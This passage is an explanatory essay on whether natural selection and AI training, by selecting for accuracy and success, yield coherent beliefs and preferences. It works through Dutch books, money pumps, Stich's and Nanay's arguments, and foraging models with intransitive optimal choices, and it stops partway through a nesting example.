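# Does selection for accurate prediction and task success produce coherent agents? Evolution and AI training compared

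## What do coherence, accuracy and success mean, and how does selection act on them?

Coherence is consistency among an agent's beliefs or among its preferences. Someone who thinks tomorrow has a 70% chance of rain and a 70% chance of being dry has incoherent beliefs. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea has incoherent preferences. Economists and statisticians build coherence into their models of rational agents, and many philosophers think rationality requires it.

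Neither natural selection nor artificial intelligence (AI) training tests directly for coherence. Natural selection favors organisms that leave offspring. AI training adjusts a system's numerical settings until it predicts text well or completes tasks. An agent with inconsistent beliefs could in principle do well by these measures, and an agent with consistent beliefs could do badly. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have therefore asked whether these processes produce coherence anyway, and under what conditions.

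### Consistent beliefs and consistent preferences

Philosophers represent a degree of belief, or credence, by a number. Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three. No credence is below 0 or above 1. A logical truth has credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. For example, it must either rain or not rain, and it cannot do both, so the credences in rain and no rain must add up to 1.

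The addition rule also imposes less obvious constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a reader who is more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. This violates the rule, because "more than five" covers both "exactly six" and "more than six", and so must get at least as much credence as "more than six".

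The classic argument for obeying the probability axioms is that an agent who violates them can be sold a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose for certain. Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in no rain. She values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at $0.90, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry at $0.20. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses $0.10 whatever the weather. If her credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from her instead.

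Such a set of bets exists for every violation of the axioms. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets at matching prices guarantees a loss to an agent whose credences obey the axioms. Whether one therefore ought to be coherent is more contentious. That conclusion assumes that the agent will trade at prices equal to her credences, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she loses nothing unless somebody places and settles the bets. She can decline to bet, and a bookmaker could mistakenly take the wrong side and give her a sure gain.

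For preferences, coherence means fitting a single consistent ranking. The best-known condition is transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A second condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that adding a third option leave the preference between the first two unchanged. A shopper who picks the cheaper of two cameras, then switches to the dearer one because the shop has put a still more expensive model beside it, violates this condition. (The "independence" axiom of expected utility theory is a different requirement, about mixtures of gambles.)

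The counterpart of the Dutch book here is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers that to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays so much more. The dean lets him switch from the full post to the assistant one, then to the associate one, then back to the full one, charging him $20 each time. He ends up with the offer he started with and is $60 poorer.

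An academic who knew all three offers in advance could escape the pump. He would foresee that taking the associate post leads him to buy back the full one, and he prefers the assistant post to that outcome, so he would stop after the first swap. But the dean can rearrange the offers. He first offers to let the academic keep the full professorship for a small fee, which would end the matter. If the academic refuses, he may take the associate post and leave. If he refuses that too, he chooses between the assistant and full posts. The academic reasons backwards that he would choose the assistant post at the last step, so he would take the associate post at the step before. Since he prefers the full post minus a small fee to the associate post, he pays at once. He has paid for something he could have kept for free, despite foreseeing every step. The pump still works, but only if the dean knows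 the cycle exactly and controls the order of the offers.

### Accuracy and success

Accuracy, which psychologists often call correspondence, is closeness to the truth. An agent's credences are more accurate the closer they are to 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods.

An incoherent forecaster can be more accurate than a coherent one. Suppose it rains. The forecaster with credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in no rain is incoherent, but her credences are only 0.1 and 0.2 away from the truth. A second forecaster has credences of 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in no rain. His credences are coherent and add up to exactly 1, but each misses by 0.9. A bookmaker can exploit her incoherence to make her lose ten cents whatever the weather. The second forecaster would consider $0.90 a fair price for a ticket that pays out only if it stays dry, and if he buys one he loses all of it. His coherence protects him only from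 sets of bets that guarantee a loss whatever the weather.

Perfectly accurate credences are coherent. They assign 1 to every true proposition and 0 to every false one, and they satisfy the probability axioms because the world itself is consistent. For example, if two propositions exclude each other, at most one is true, so at most one gets credence 1, and "one or the other" gets credence 1 exactly when one of them does. This is the only firm link between accuracy and coherence, and it holds only when accuracy is perfect. Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, as the second forecaster's case shows.

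Unless accuracy is perfect, it only limits how incoherent credences can be. If two complementary credences are each within e of a coherent pair, their sum can miss 1 by at most 2e, which happens when both errors are as large as possible and in the same direction. The first forecaster's largest error is 0.2, which would allow a discrepancy of 0.4, but her discrepancy is only 0.1 because her two errors partly cancel. The bound loosens as the number of alternatives grows, because small errors can add up to a large inconsistency. In a race between a hundred equally matched runners, a punter who gives each a 0.02 chance is off by only 0.01 on each, but his credences add up to 2. A bookmaker could sell him a full set of tickets for $2 when only one of them pays $1. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel, 2017) shows that, for suitable measures, certain ways of reducing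 incoherence always improve accuracy, but concludes that preferring more accuracy and preferring less incoherence are compatible, not equivalent.

Success is the score that a process selects on, such as number of offspring in evolution, or reward or low prediction error in training. It is related to coherent preferences roughly as accuracy is related to coherent beliefs. Suppose each option would yield a fixed score, whatever the other options are and whatever state the agent is in. An agent that always took the highest-scoring option would then choose transitively, and adding a third option would never reverse its choice between two others, because the scores rank all the options in a single order. But coherent preferences do not guarantee success, just as coherent beliefs do not guarantee accuracy. An animal that always prefers the less nutritious of any two foods has transitive preferences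 but is unlikely to thrive.

This link also weakens when agents are less than perfect. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Thorstad describes a car buyer who always takes the cheapest automatic and considers safety only when prices are exactly equal. This rule is transitive but rather silly. A better rule ignores price differences under $1,000 and, when prices are that close, picks the clearly safer car. Suppose the buyer has three automatics to choose from.

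| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

The buyer picks A over B and B over C on safety, then C over A on price, which is a cycle. Thorstad sees this as an example of a general trade-off for agents with limited time and computing power. Having more decision methods makes an agent more likely to decide well across varied problems, but also more likely to use different methods on two similar problems. The example shows that performance can improve while consistency declines, though one example can't show how common the trade-off is.

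### How selection works

Selection in the broad sense needs variation, a score on which the variants differ, and some means of retaining what scored well.

In natural selection, the variants are organisms with heritable differences, the score is the number of offspring, and inheritance retains the differences. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes one round of selection as q′ = wq, where q is a type's share of the population, q′ is its share afterwards, and w is its relative fitness, scaled so that the average is 1. If two types start with equal shares and one leaves eleven offspring for every nine of the other, their shares after one generation are 55% and 45%. After ten generations at the same rates, the first type makes up about 88% of the population. Fitness here depends only on the offspring that organisms had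 in the conditions they met, so a disposition to accept a ruinous sequence of trades doesn't lower an animal's fitness where nobody offers those trades.

Gradient descent, the standard method for training AI models, works on a single model, a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training on prediction, the model assigns probabilities to the next word of a passage, and the training program computes a loss, which is larger when the model gave less probability to the actual next word. The program then uses calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and moves every parameter a small step downhill: new value = old value − step size × slope. With a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, a parameter falls by 0.02, which lowers the loss by roughly 0.04. The program repeats this over many batches of text. The variants here are possible small adjustments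 to one model, not rival organisms. The slopes show which of these lower the loss, and the program retains the adjustments it makes by starting the next step from the new values. The loss covers only the passages in the training data, and it contains no term that checks the model's answer to one question against its answer to another unless the designers add one.

Reinforcement learning replaces the correct next word with a reward for what the system does. The system has a policy, which gives each available action a probability in each situation. After each action, the training program makes that action more likely if it earned more reward than usual and less likely if it earned less. In a simple version, each parameter changes by step size × (R − b) × slope, where R is the reward, b is the average reward so far, and slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the probability of the action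 taken changes with that parameter. Variation comes from randomness in the choice of actions. Selection acts only on behavior in situations that occur, and this limits it more here than in prediction because the policy helps determine which situations arise. For example, an agent that never enters a market earns no reward or penalty for how it would have traded there.

Behaviour in unscored situations can still change, because the same genes or parameters produce behaviour in many situations. A change retained for its effects in one situation carries over to others, but selection does not directly correct its effects in the unscored ones.

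Frank puts natural selection, gradient descent and a range of other learning methods into one mathematical form. His starting point is the Price equation, which splits the change in the average value of any trait θ into two parts:

change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

The first part of the equation is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, or how much more of the trait high-scoring variants have. The second part covers changes in the trait between rounds, as when offspring differ from their parents. As the variants cluster more tightly around one point, the slope that gradient descent uses replaces the covariance. Frank states that the equation is a way of describing change, not an empirical hypothesis, so the shared form is not evidence that evolution and training produce similar agents.

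Selection for score can raise average coherence as a by-product, but only to the extent that coherence and score are correlated among the variants that exist. They may be correlated because incoherence itself lowers the score, as when the punter loses money to the bookmaker. Or coherence may have no effect on the score but be correlated with a trait that does. Suppose coherence and accuracy, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.3, and selection acts on accuracy alone with a strength of 0.1. Average coherence then rises by 0.03 standard deviations in that round. The car buyer's improved rule suggests that the correlation can also be negative, in which case selection for accuracy would lower average coherence.

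An inconsistency's effect on the average score depends on how often it matters and how much it lowers the score each time. One that loses a tenth of the score in one situation out of ten thousand reduces the average by one part in a hundred thousand, and chance differences between variants can easily outweigh an effect that small.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, argues that an agent gets more reward or fitness if it stops making circular trades. Strong and general optimisation should therefore, it argues, remove any incoherence that does damage and is easy to remove, even if no one has identified it as irrational. The article also acknowledges the main exception, which is that a selection process could be strong enough to produce a capable agent yet certain to overlook some particular inconsistency. Whether coherence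 is a by-product of selecting for something else therefore depends on which inconsistencies lower an agent's score in the situations it meets, and on what else changes when selection removes them.

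## Does natural selection favour true beliefs?

Animals can die from being wrong about where to find water or where a leopard is, so it seems that natural selection should favour animals whose beliefs are mostly true. W. V. Quine wrote in 1969 that creatures whose inductions are always wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die" before they reproduce. *The selective advantage of representing correctly* (Nanay 2023) groups this remark with similar ones by other philosophers. Jerry Fodor wrote in 1981 that Darwinian selection guarantees that organisms either know the elements of logic or die out. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1987 that it guarantees that most of an organism's beliefs will be true, though he allowed for rare exceptions. He and Ryan McKay later argued in *The Evolution of Misbelief* that some false beliefs are themselves adaptive.

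### The optimistic argument and its critics

Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, set out the optimistic argument in three steps before attacking it:

1. Natural selection favours ways of forming beliefs that generally yield true ones, because true beliefs generally help an organism cope with its environment.
2. A way of forming beliefs that generally yields true ones is rational.
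3. So natural selection favours rational ways of forming beliefs.

If this argument is right, psychologists who think they have found systematic irrationality in people must have misread their results. Stich thought the psychologists were right, and he rejected both of its premises. In one of the experiments he describes, 128 university students had to say which of four half-hidden cards they needed to uncover to test an "if … then" rule, and only five answered correctly.

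Stich used John Garcia's experiments on rats to argue against the first premise. Garcia's group gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode the rats strongly avoided that flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as twelve hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage or pellets of a particular size. They behaved as if they believed that anything with that taste would make them very ill. This was false in the laboratory, since the radiation had made them ill. Stich guessed that it is usually false in the wild too, because rats probably catch most of their illnesses from viruses and bacteria that don't travel in distinctively flavoured food. He knew of no studies on the point, but his argument holds as long as such a finding would not surprise a biologist. If eating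 poison is bad enough, a rat that wrongly blames its food most of the time can still leave more offspring than a rat that is usually right.

Stich argued against the second premise with the example of a toad that learns in one trial to avoid a noxious kind of millipede, but keeps swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it is full of them. Snapping at small moving things mostly gets toads food where they normally live, but Stich doubted that this makes it rational to treat pellets as food. He conceded that it is hard to say what would be rational for a toad, and relied more on the example of people who use a rule of thumb outside the setting where it works. Someone who assumes that causes resemble their effects may do well enough with simple problems but badly with the causes of disease or crime. So even if selection has made our reasoning reliable on the problems our ancestors faced,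 we can't assume that it is reliable on new ones.

Feldman (1988), in *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, thought that some of Stich's criticisms failed because they rested on unsubstantiated interpretations of psychological experiments. The rats' behaviour can also be interpreted in more than one way. A rat that avoids a flavour may believe that the flavour is deadly, or may only treat it as a risk not worth taking. Stich replied to a version of this worry that selection could produce over-cautious beliefs just as it produces over-cautious aversions. That is plausible, but it makes the rats an analogy for over-cautious belief rather than an example of it.

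Feldman nevertheless rejected the optimistic argument, on two grounds. The first is that even if rational strategies are advantageous, it does not follow that we use them. Selection can only spread variants that exist, and it doesn't always spread the best of those. The gene variant behind sickle-cell disease protects people with one copy against malaria and makes people with two copies ill. Where malaria is common, the best combination is one sickle-cell copy and one normal copy, but two parents with this combination will on average pass two sickle-cell copies to a quarter of their children. Selection therefore can't give everyone the best combination. The same could in principle be true of a gene that improved reasoning.

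Reliable reasoning also takes time and energy. *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (Wrenn, 2010) points out that real minds must reach conclusions quickly enough to act on them, and must cope when many of their starting beliefs are false. Under these conditions, a rougher method may work better than one that is perfect given unlimited time and true premises.

Feldman's other reason is that selection need not favour only, or even mainly, reliable strategies. Stich had already given the main argument for this, which he repeated in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). An animal that infers danger from very slight evidence will have more false beliefs than a calmer one, but may be more likely to survive. Nanay follows the philosopher Christopher Stephens in calling this the "better safe than sorry" argument.

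### Better safe than sorry

Suppose one berry in ten is poisonous. For an animal, eating a safe berry is worth 1, eating a poisonous one is worth −100, and leaving a berry alone is worth 0. An animal that eats every berry averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 per berry, while one that avoids them all averages 0.

A third animal can tell the berries apart, but not perfectly. It is right about a fraction *a* of the safe berries and the same fraction of the poisonous ones, and it eats those it takes to be safe. Its average is

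0.9*a* − 10(1 − *a*) = 10.9*a* − 10,

which is above 0 only if *a* is more than about 91.7%. At 90% accuracy it loses 0.19 per berry. If the cautious animal avoids berries because it believes each one is poisonous, it is wrong nine times in ten, and still does better than an animal that is right nine times in ten.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to success here because eating a poisonous berry does far more harm than rejecting a safe one. Suppose an animal rejects half of the safe berries but eats only one in a hundred of the poisonous ones. It judges only about 55% of berries correctly, yet it gains an average of 0.9 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.35 per berry. An animal that judged 94% of each kind correctly would gain only about 0.25.

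The example assumes that an animal loses nothing by passing up a berry. If food is so scarce that an animal loses 5 for each berry it passes up, the third animal needs to be right only about 64% of the time to do better than one that avoids them all. Dennett replied to Stich that false beliefs are rarely beneficial. Nanay doubts this, and such cases need not be rare when the losses from different errors are this unequal, though how much an animal benefits from caution depends on what it gives up.

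A stronger reply is that the cautious animal need not have a false belief. Suppose it has a credence of 0.1 that a given berry is poisonous, and this is correct. Eating the berry has an expected value of −9.1, so the animal leaves it alone. It should eat a berry only if the chance of poison is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. It therefore behaves just like the animal that is certain every berry is poisonous, and while they face only this choice, selection on behaviour can't favour either. Garcia's rats may be similar, since a rat with plenty of other food has good reason to avoid a flavour that has even a small chance of being deadly.

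The berry example shows that selection can favour cautious behaviour over behaviour guided by a fairly accurate detector, but not that it favours false beliefs. The reply doesn't show that selection favours true beliefs either, because an animal that classes every berry as poisonous gets the same result without keeping track of probabilities.

### When one belief serves several decisions

The two animals act differently when each applies its belief to another decision. Suppose a young animal has swallowed one of these berries, and its parent can make it vomit. Vomiting removes the poison, but the young animal loses 20 in food and strength. If the parent does nothing, the expected loss is only 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it should not intervene. The table shows the average result of each belief in each decision.

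| Belief about the berry | Deciding whether to eat it | After a young animal swallows it |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly poisonous | 0 (leaves it) | −20 (induces vomiting) |
| Certainly safe | −9.1 (eats it) | −10 (does nothing) |
| 10% chance of poison | 0 (leaves it) | −10 (does nothing) |

Avoiding a berry makes sense if the chance that it is poisonous is above about 1%, while inducing vomiting after eating one makes sense only if the chance is above 20%. Suppose the true chance is between these thresholds. An animal that can only class berries as poisonous or safe, and acts on that classification, will get one of the two decisions wrong, whereas an animal that acts on an accurate credence will get both right.

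The accurate credence still may not be worth having. Suppose keeping track of probabilities reduces an animal's fitness by *k* for each berry it meets, and a young animal swallows a berry once for every *n* berries met. The credence then does better than a belief that the berry is certainly poisonous only if 10/*n* is greater than *k*. For *n* = 1,000, *k* must be below 0.01. The benefit of accuracy can more easily outweigh this loss when a belief serves more decisions and their stakes differ more.

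This also helps with a well-known example of Alvin Plantinga's, which Van Eyghen and Bennett discuss. A person thinks a predator is cute and wants to pet it, but also thinks that the best way to pet an animal is to run away from it. He runs, and survives. Two false beliefs have produced the right behaviour, and selection could act only on the behaviour. But if he applies his belief about petting to other animals, he will also run away from any harmless one he wants to touch. To behave sensibly, he would need further false beliefs to correct for this one in every other situation. That is possible, but each correction would have to arise and spread, whereas one true belief about how to approach things would work in all those situations.

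Van Eyghen and Bennett report a related argument by John Wilkins and Paul Griffiths, who say that people with mostly false everyday beliefs about their physical surroundings would keep colliding with things and losing their way. They conclude that selection should favour faculties that make such beliefs at least roughly true. "Roughly" is needed because many common-sense ideas are inaccurate. For example, we think of a table as solid, but physicists describe it as mostly empty space. Wilkins and Griffiths do not extend the argument to moral or religious beliefs, because they think evolution can explain those beliefs equally well whether or not they are true.

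One view of perception is that "fitness beats truth", so selection should produce senses that sort things by how useful they are, not by their real properties. A small example shows when this could happen. An animal chooses between two sites, each equally likely to have low, medium or high water, independently of the other. A medium site is worth 10, and the others are worth 0 because low sites are dry and high ones flood. The animal's senses can sort sites into just two categories. If they separate medium from the rest, the animal gets medium water whenever either site has it, and averages 5.6. If they separate low from the rest, which keeps the categories in order of quantity, it averages 4.4.

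Now suppose the animal sometimes needs a site for spawning, where high water is worth 10, medium 5 and low 0. Senses tuned to drinking don't help it choose a spawning site, because a medium site is worth 5 and a site that is either low or high is also worth 5 on average. The animal with the ordered categories averages 6.7, and it does better overall once spawning makes up more than 40% of its choices. Neither animal misperceives anything, but they pick up different facts, and the one that tracks quantity can use its information for more than one goal. Flexible goals can therefore favour senses that track what is there, although an animal with one fixed goal, or with room for a separate sense for each goal, gains nothing from such senses.

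### Which truths matter

In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich considered the claim that selection favours true beliefs about important things, even if it doesn't favour true beliefs in general. He objected that nobody had said which truths are important. If they are just the truths that increase fitness, the claim is trivially true.

Stich also questioned why truth in particular should matter. His 1991 précis of *The Fragmentation of Reason* describes truth as one of a large family of similar properties. We call a belief true when the state of affairs we assign to it obtains, but we could have assigned states of affairs to beliefs differently, and Stich thinks we would be better off with beliefs that counted as true on some other assignment. In one of his examples, which Wrenn retells, a man called Harry dies in a crash after catching a plane that he correctly believed left at 7:45. He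 would have lived if he had believed that it left at 8:45. Wrenn replies that truth could be useful even if something else would be more useful, just as a moped can be a good way to get to work even if there are better ones. (Wrenn denies that truth is useful in this sense, but for other reasons.) We can also learn little about selection from Harry's case, because organisms can inherit tendencies but not single lucky beliefs, and a tendency to get departure times wrong by an hour would not generally save lives.

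Nanay makes the same distinction between single beliefs and the mechanisms that produce them. He then uses Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between two ways a mechanism can be reliable. A mechanism has high *Cartesian* reliability if what it leads the animal to believe is usually true, so that Pr(*p* | the animal believes *p*) is high. It has high *Jamesian* reliability if the animal usually notices the facts, so that Pr(the animal believes *p* | *p*) is high. The animal that takes every berry to be poisonous has perfect Jamesian reliability about poison, because it never misses a poisonous berry, but its Cartesian reliability is only 10%.

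Animals with limited senses and brains generally gain one kind of reliability by losing some of the other. Nanay imagines a mouse that takes anything approaching, even the shadow of a plane, to be a cat. If many of the cats nearby have no whiskers, this mouse will outlive one that waits for whiskers and a cat's smell. It will do worse if food is scarce and running away uses a lot of energy. The best balance can also differ within one animal, which may need to notice every predator but eat only what it is sure is food. Nanay concludes that neither kind of reliability is an advantage in every environment, so selection doesn't favour reliable beliefs as such.

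Nanay makes an exception for what he calls pragmatic representations, which guide an action while the animal performs it. To reach for an apple, grip it and lift it, an animal has to represent where the apple is, how big it is and roughly how heavy it is. These representations are probably unconscious and quite unlike beliefs. Correct ones can still do harm. They would help an animal pick up a poisonous mushroom, and Nanay adds that correctly representing a hand grenade's path could help him catch it and die, though the same mechanism would also help him duck. An animal without it could hardly do anything successfully, so Nanay thinks its reliability is an advantage in every environment. This also answers Stich's charge of circularity, because Nanay picks out the important representations by their role in action, not by their effect on fitness.

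Nanay also argues that the trade-off disappears for these representations. An animal needs to notice things wherever they are, and if it correctly represents things in every position, it can't often represent them in the wrong position. This is true on average but not for each position. Suppose 99% of fruit hangs to an animal's right and 1% to its left, and it locates fruit on either side correctly 95% of the time. Then 95% of its representations are correct, but when it represents a fruit as being on the left, it is correct only about 16% of the time.

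Mistakes in action can also differ in how much harm they do. A monkey that jumps slightly too far may still catch the branch, while one that falls short may die, so a tendency to overestimate distances could help. As with the berries, an accurate estimate plus a safety margin would work just as well. Nanay's argument best supports the modest claim that an animal must represent its immediate surroundings accurately enough to act at all.

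### When more error comes with finer distinctions

So far the animals have mostly formed beliefs about the same thing. *Hypotheses that attribute false beliefs* (Roche and Sober, 2020) shows that animals that risk false beliefs can also be fitter than animals that never err. It begins with organisms that all judge whether the same proposition is true and always do better by judging correctly. Other things being equal, selection then favours the organisms with lower error rates. This result changes when organisms sort the world into different categories from one another.

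Roche and Sober compare two frogs that meet flies and small metal pellets. The safe frog can't tell them apart. It believes only "that's a fly or a pellet", which is always true, and eats both. The risky frog believes "that's a fly" or "that's a pellet" and eats only what it takes for a fly, but sometimes it gets them the wrong way round. Let a fly be present with probability *f* and a pellet with probability *g*. Eating a fly brings a benefit *b*, and eating a pellet has a cost *c*. The risky frog mistakes a fly for a pellet with probability *e*₁ and a pellet for a fly with probability *e*₂. It gains on the safe frog whenever it correctly rejects a pellet, and loses whenever it wrongly rejects a fly, so it does better if

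*c* × *g* × (1 − *e*₂) > *b* × *f* × *e*₁.

In their numerical example, flies are present an eighth of the time and pellets five eighths. Eating a fly gains the frog 2, and eating a pellet loses the frog 80. Even if the risky frog is wrong about 90% of both flies and pellets, the left side is 5 and the right side is 0.225. Only about 2% of its "that's a fly" beliefs are true, but it does better than a frog with no false beliefs.

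These numbers favour the risky frog, however, because the safe frog eats every pellet and loses 80 each time. A frog that ate neither flies nor pellets would do far better than both. Roche and Sober acknowledge that the inequality would be different if the safe frog refused everything, but say the lesson would be the same. Making distinctions could indeed still help, but the risky frog could no longer make massive errors and come out ahead. With their numbers, it would have to be wrong less than about 0.5% of the time.

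They present the result as a possibility and do not claim that any actual organism works this way. But they think the general conditions are common, since many animals live among more bad food than good, and bad food often harms them more than good food helps. The frogs illustrate how an animal can avoid false beliefs by having vague ones. If selection favours animals that can tell more things apart, it may increase the number of mistakes they make.

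### From truth to consistency

Most of these arguments are about whether beliefs are true, and the forecasters in the first section showed that accuracy and coherence do not always go together. The animal that is certain every berry is poisonous is usually wrong, but its credences of 1 in "poisonous" and 0 in "safe" are coherent. Selection for caution could therefore make beliefs less accurate without making them less coherent.

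Stich's attack on the second premise is broader, because it concerns rules of inference as well as the beliefs they produce. He points out that psychologists who study reasoning test people against logic, probability theory and decision theory, and that defining "rational" as whatever selection has favoured would miss their point. In one of his examples, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people personality sketches and asked how likely it was that the person described belonged to various groups. When a sketch made someone seem unlikely to be a lawyer but likely to be a Republican, people rated "Republican lawyer" as more likely than "lawyer". This violates the probability axioms, because every Republican lawyer is a lawyer.

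Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge how well the sketch fits each stereotype and average the two. With 0.1 for "lawyer" and 0.9 for "Republican", the average is 0.5, but the probability of being both can't be above 0.1. In the version Stich describes, different people rated the single and the combined groups, so the conflict was between different people's answers, not within one person's. But if people do average in this way, the rule will give each person incoherent credences whenever the two figures differ. An ancestor could have used such a rule successfully to pick out the most typical member of a group, and there would then have been little selection pressure to replace it.

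In another version of the card experiment, people had to check whether sealed envelopes had the right stamp, and 22 out of 24 answered correctly. Similar people failed to apply the same "if … then" logic to a rule about vowels and even numbers. If selection acted only on reasoning about familiar matters, it could have left people with good habits in those areas and no general grasp of logic, contrary to what Fodor thought.

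The opposite possibility has some theoretical support. Lo and Zhang (2021) show in a simple model of repeated choice between two options that, in certain randomly varying environments, selection produces behaviour that follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences in light of new evidence. The individuals in the model are mindless, so the result shows that selection can produce behaviour that fits a coherent rule, but not that the organisms have coherent beliefs.

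An animal could class the berries as poisonous when it is looking for food and as safe when its young have swallowed one. These beliefs contradict each other, but the animal leaves the berries alone and doesn't induce vomiting, so it does exactly as well as the animal with an accurate credence of 0.1. Selection acting on those two decisions therefore doesn't favour removing the contradiction.

If the share of poisonous berries rises to 30%, inducing vomiting becomes worthwhile, because it loses 20 while doing nothing loses an average of 30. An animal with a single credence can learn this from its own foraging and apply it to its young. An animal with two separate beliefs has to learn it again for its young, and loses an extra 10 on average each time until it does. Consistency helps here because the animal can apply what it learns in one situation to another, and how much it helps depends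 on how often conditions change.

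## Can fitness-maximising behaviour look inconsistent?

In the first section, we linked success to transitive choice by assuming that each option has a fixed value. But in nature, the value of a feeding place can depend on how hungry the animal is and on where else it could feed tomorrow. Biologists have built models in which the best choices form a cycle, or in which adding an option reverses the choice between two others. Whether such choices are really inconsistent depends on what we take the animal to be choosing between.

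### An unchosen option as insurance

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, modelled an animal that has to survive the winter. It has a store of energy and starves if the store runs out. Each feeding option has some probability of providing food and some probability that a predator kills the animal. The choices that give the animal its best chance of surviving can be intransitive, because an option it doesn't take now can still help it survive a run of bad luck later.

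Suppose an animal has two days of winter left and must find food on at least one of them. It has three places where it might feed.

| | Chance per day that a predator kills it | Chance per day of finding food |
|---|---|---|
| Thicket | 0% | 40% |
| Meadow | 10% | 70% |
| Lake shore | 10% | 95% |

The animal can choose between the same two of these places on both days. If it eats on the first day, it spends the second in the safer place. If it doesn't, it goes where it is most likely to find food without being killed. Its chance of doing so is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% in the meadow and 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% on the shore.

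- **Thicket or meadow.** Starting in the thicket gives a survival chance of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.63 = 77.8%. Starting in the meadow gives 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.63) = 80.0%, so the animal should start in the meadow.
- **Thicket or shore.** Starting in the thicket gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.855 = 91.3%. Starting on the shore gives 0.9 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.855) = 89.3%, so the animal should start in the thicket.
- **Meadow or shore.** They are equally dangerous and the shore has more food, so the animal should start on the shore.

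It therefore chooses the meadow over the thicket, the thicket over the shore, and the shore over the meadow. The thicket is safe but has little food, so starting there makes sense only if the animal can probably find food elsewhere the next day. The shore is reliable enough for this, but the meadow isn't. The animal is equally hungry before each choice, so differences in hunger can't explain the cycle.

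If all three places are available, the animal should start in the thicket. Adding the shore reverses its choice between the thicket and the meadow, even though it doesn't go to the shore first. Trimmer (2013), in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*, found the same kind of reversal in a model with energy reserves of up to 50 units. The model's three options carry a 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% risk of death, and provide food 40%, 60% and 100% of the time, respectively. With middling reserves, an animal should take the second option if only the first two are available, but the first if all three are.

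### Food that may disappear or return

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that an animal can violate both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives while getting food at the highest possible rate. In their model, a food available now may soon disappear, or a better one may soon return. Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, work through a simple version with three foods, each keeping the animal busy for a fixed time.

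| Food | Energy | Time | Energy per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |

A and C disappear after one unit of time, whether or not the animal takes them. B stays available, and a food that is absent at the start never appears. We can compare what the animal gets over 20 units of time:

- **A or B.** A takes up the whole period and provides 20 units of energy. The animal can eat B four times and get 32, so it should take B.
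- **B or C.** The animal can eat C and then B twice, which provides 18 + 16 = 34. This is better than 32, so it should take C.
- **A or C.** After eating C the animal has nothing else to eat, so it gets only 18. It should take A.

These choices also form a cycle. If all three foods are available, the animal should take C, because it can then eat B twice. Adding B therefore switches its choice from A to C.

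The result depends on the animal having nothing useful to do after eating C. If it could find other food worth more than 2 units in the remaining time, it should take C over A, and the cycle would disappear. The cycle would also disappear if the same foods were always available, since the animal should keep eating whichever food provides the most energy per unit of time.

A poor meal can be the best choice when a better food may return. Suppose C will come back in 5 units of time, and meanwhile the animal can have either A, which provides 20 units of energy and takes 20 units of time, or a snack that provides 4 and takes 5. The snack provides energy more slowly than A, but an animal that eats the snack and then C gets 22 units of energy in 15 units of time. In BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational*, the behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty says that an animal in this position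 is really deciding whether to spend time on this item or keep looking.

The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives two conditions for selection to favour such preferences: the current options are a guide to those in the near future, and at least one option takes a different amount of time from the others. It describes this result as more general than earlier ones, which relied on changes in the animal's own state.

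### When relatives share the same weather

An animal's best choice can also depend on what happens to its relatives at the same time. The following example about where to nest is adapted, with a slightly different setting, from *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012). A nest in a valley produces 3 offspring in a dry year and none in a wet one, because the valley floods. A nest on a ridge produces 3 in a wet year and none in a dry one. Each year has a 75% chance of being dry, and all the animals experience the same weather.

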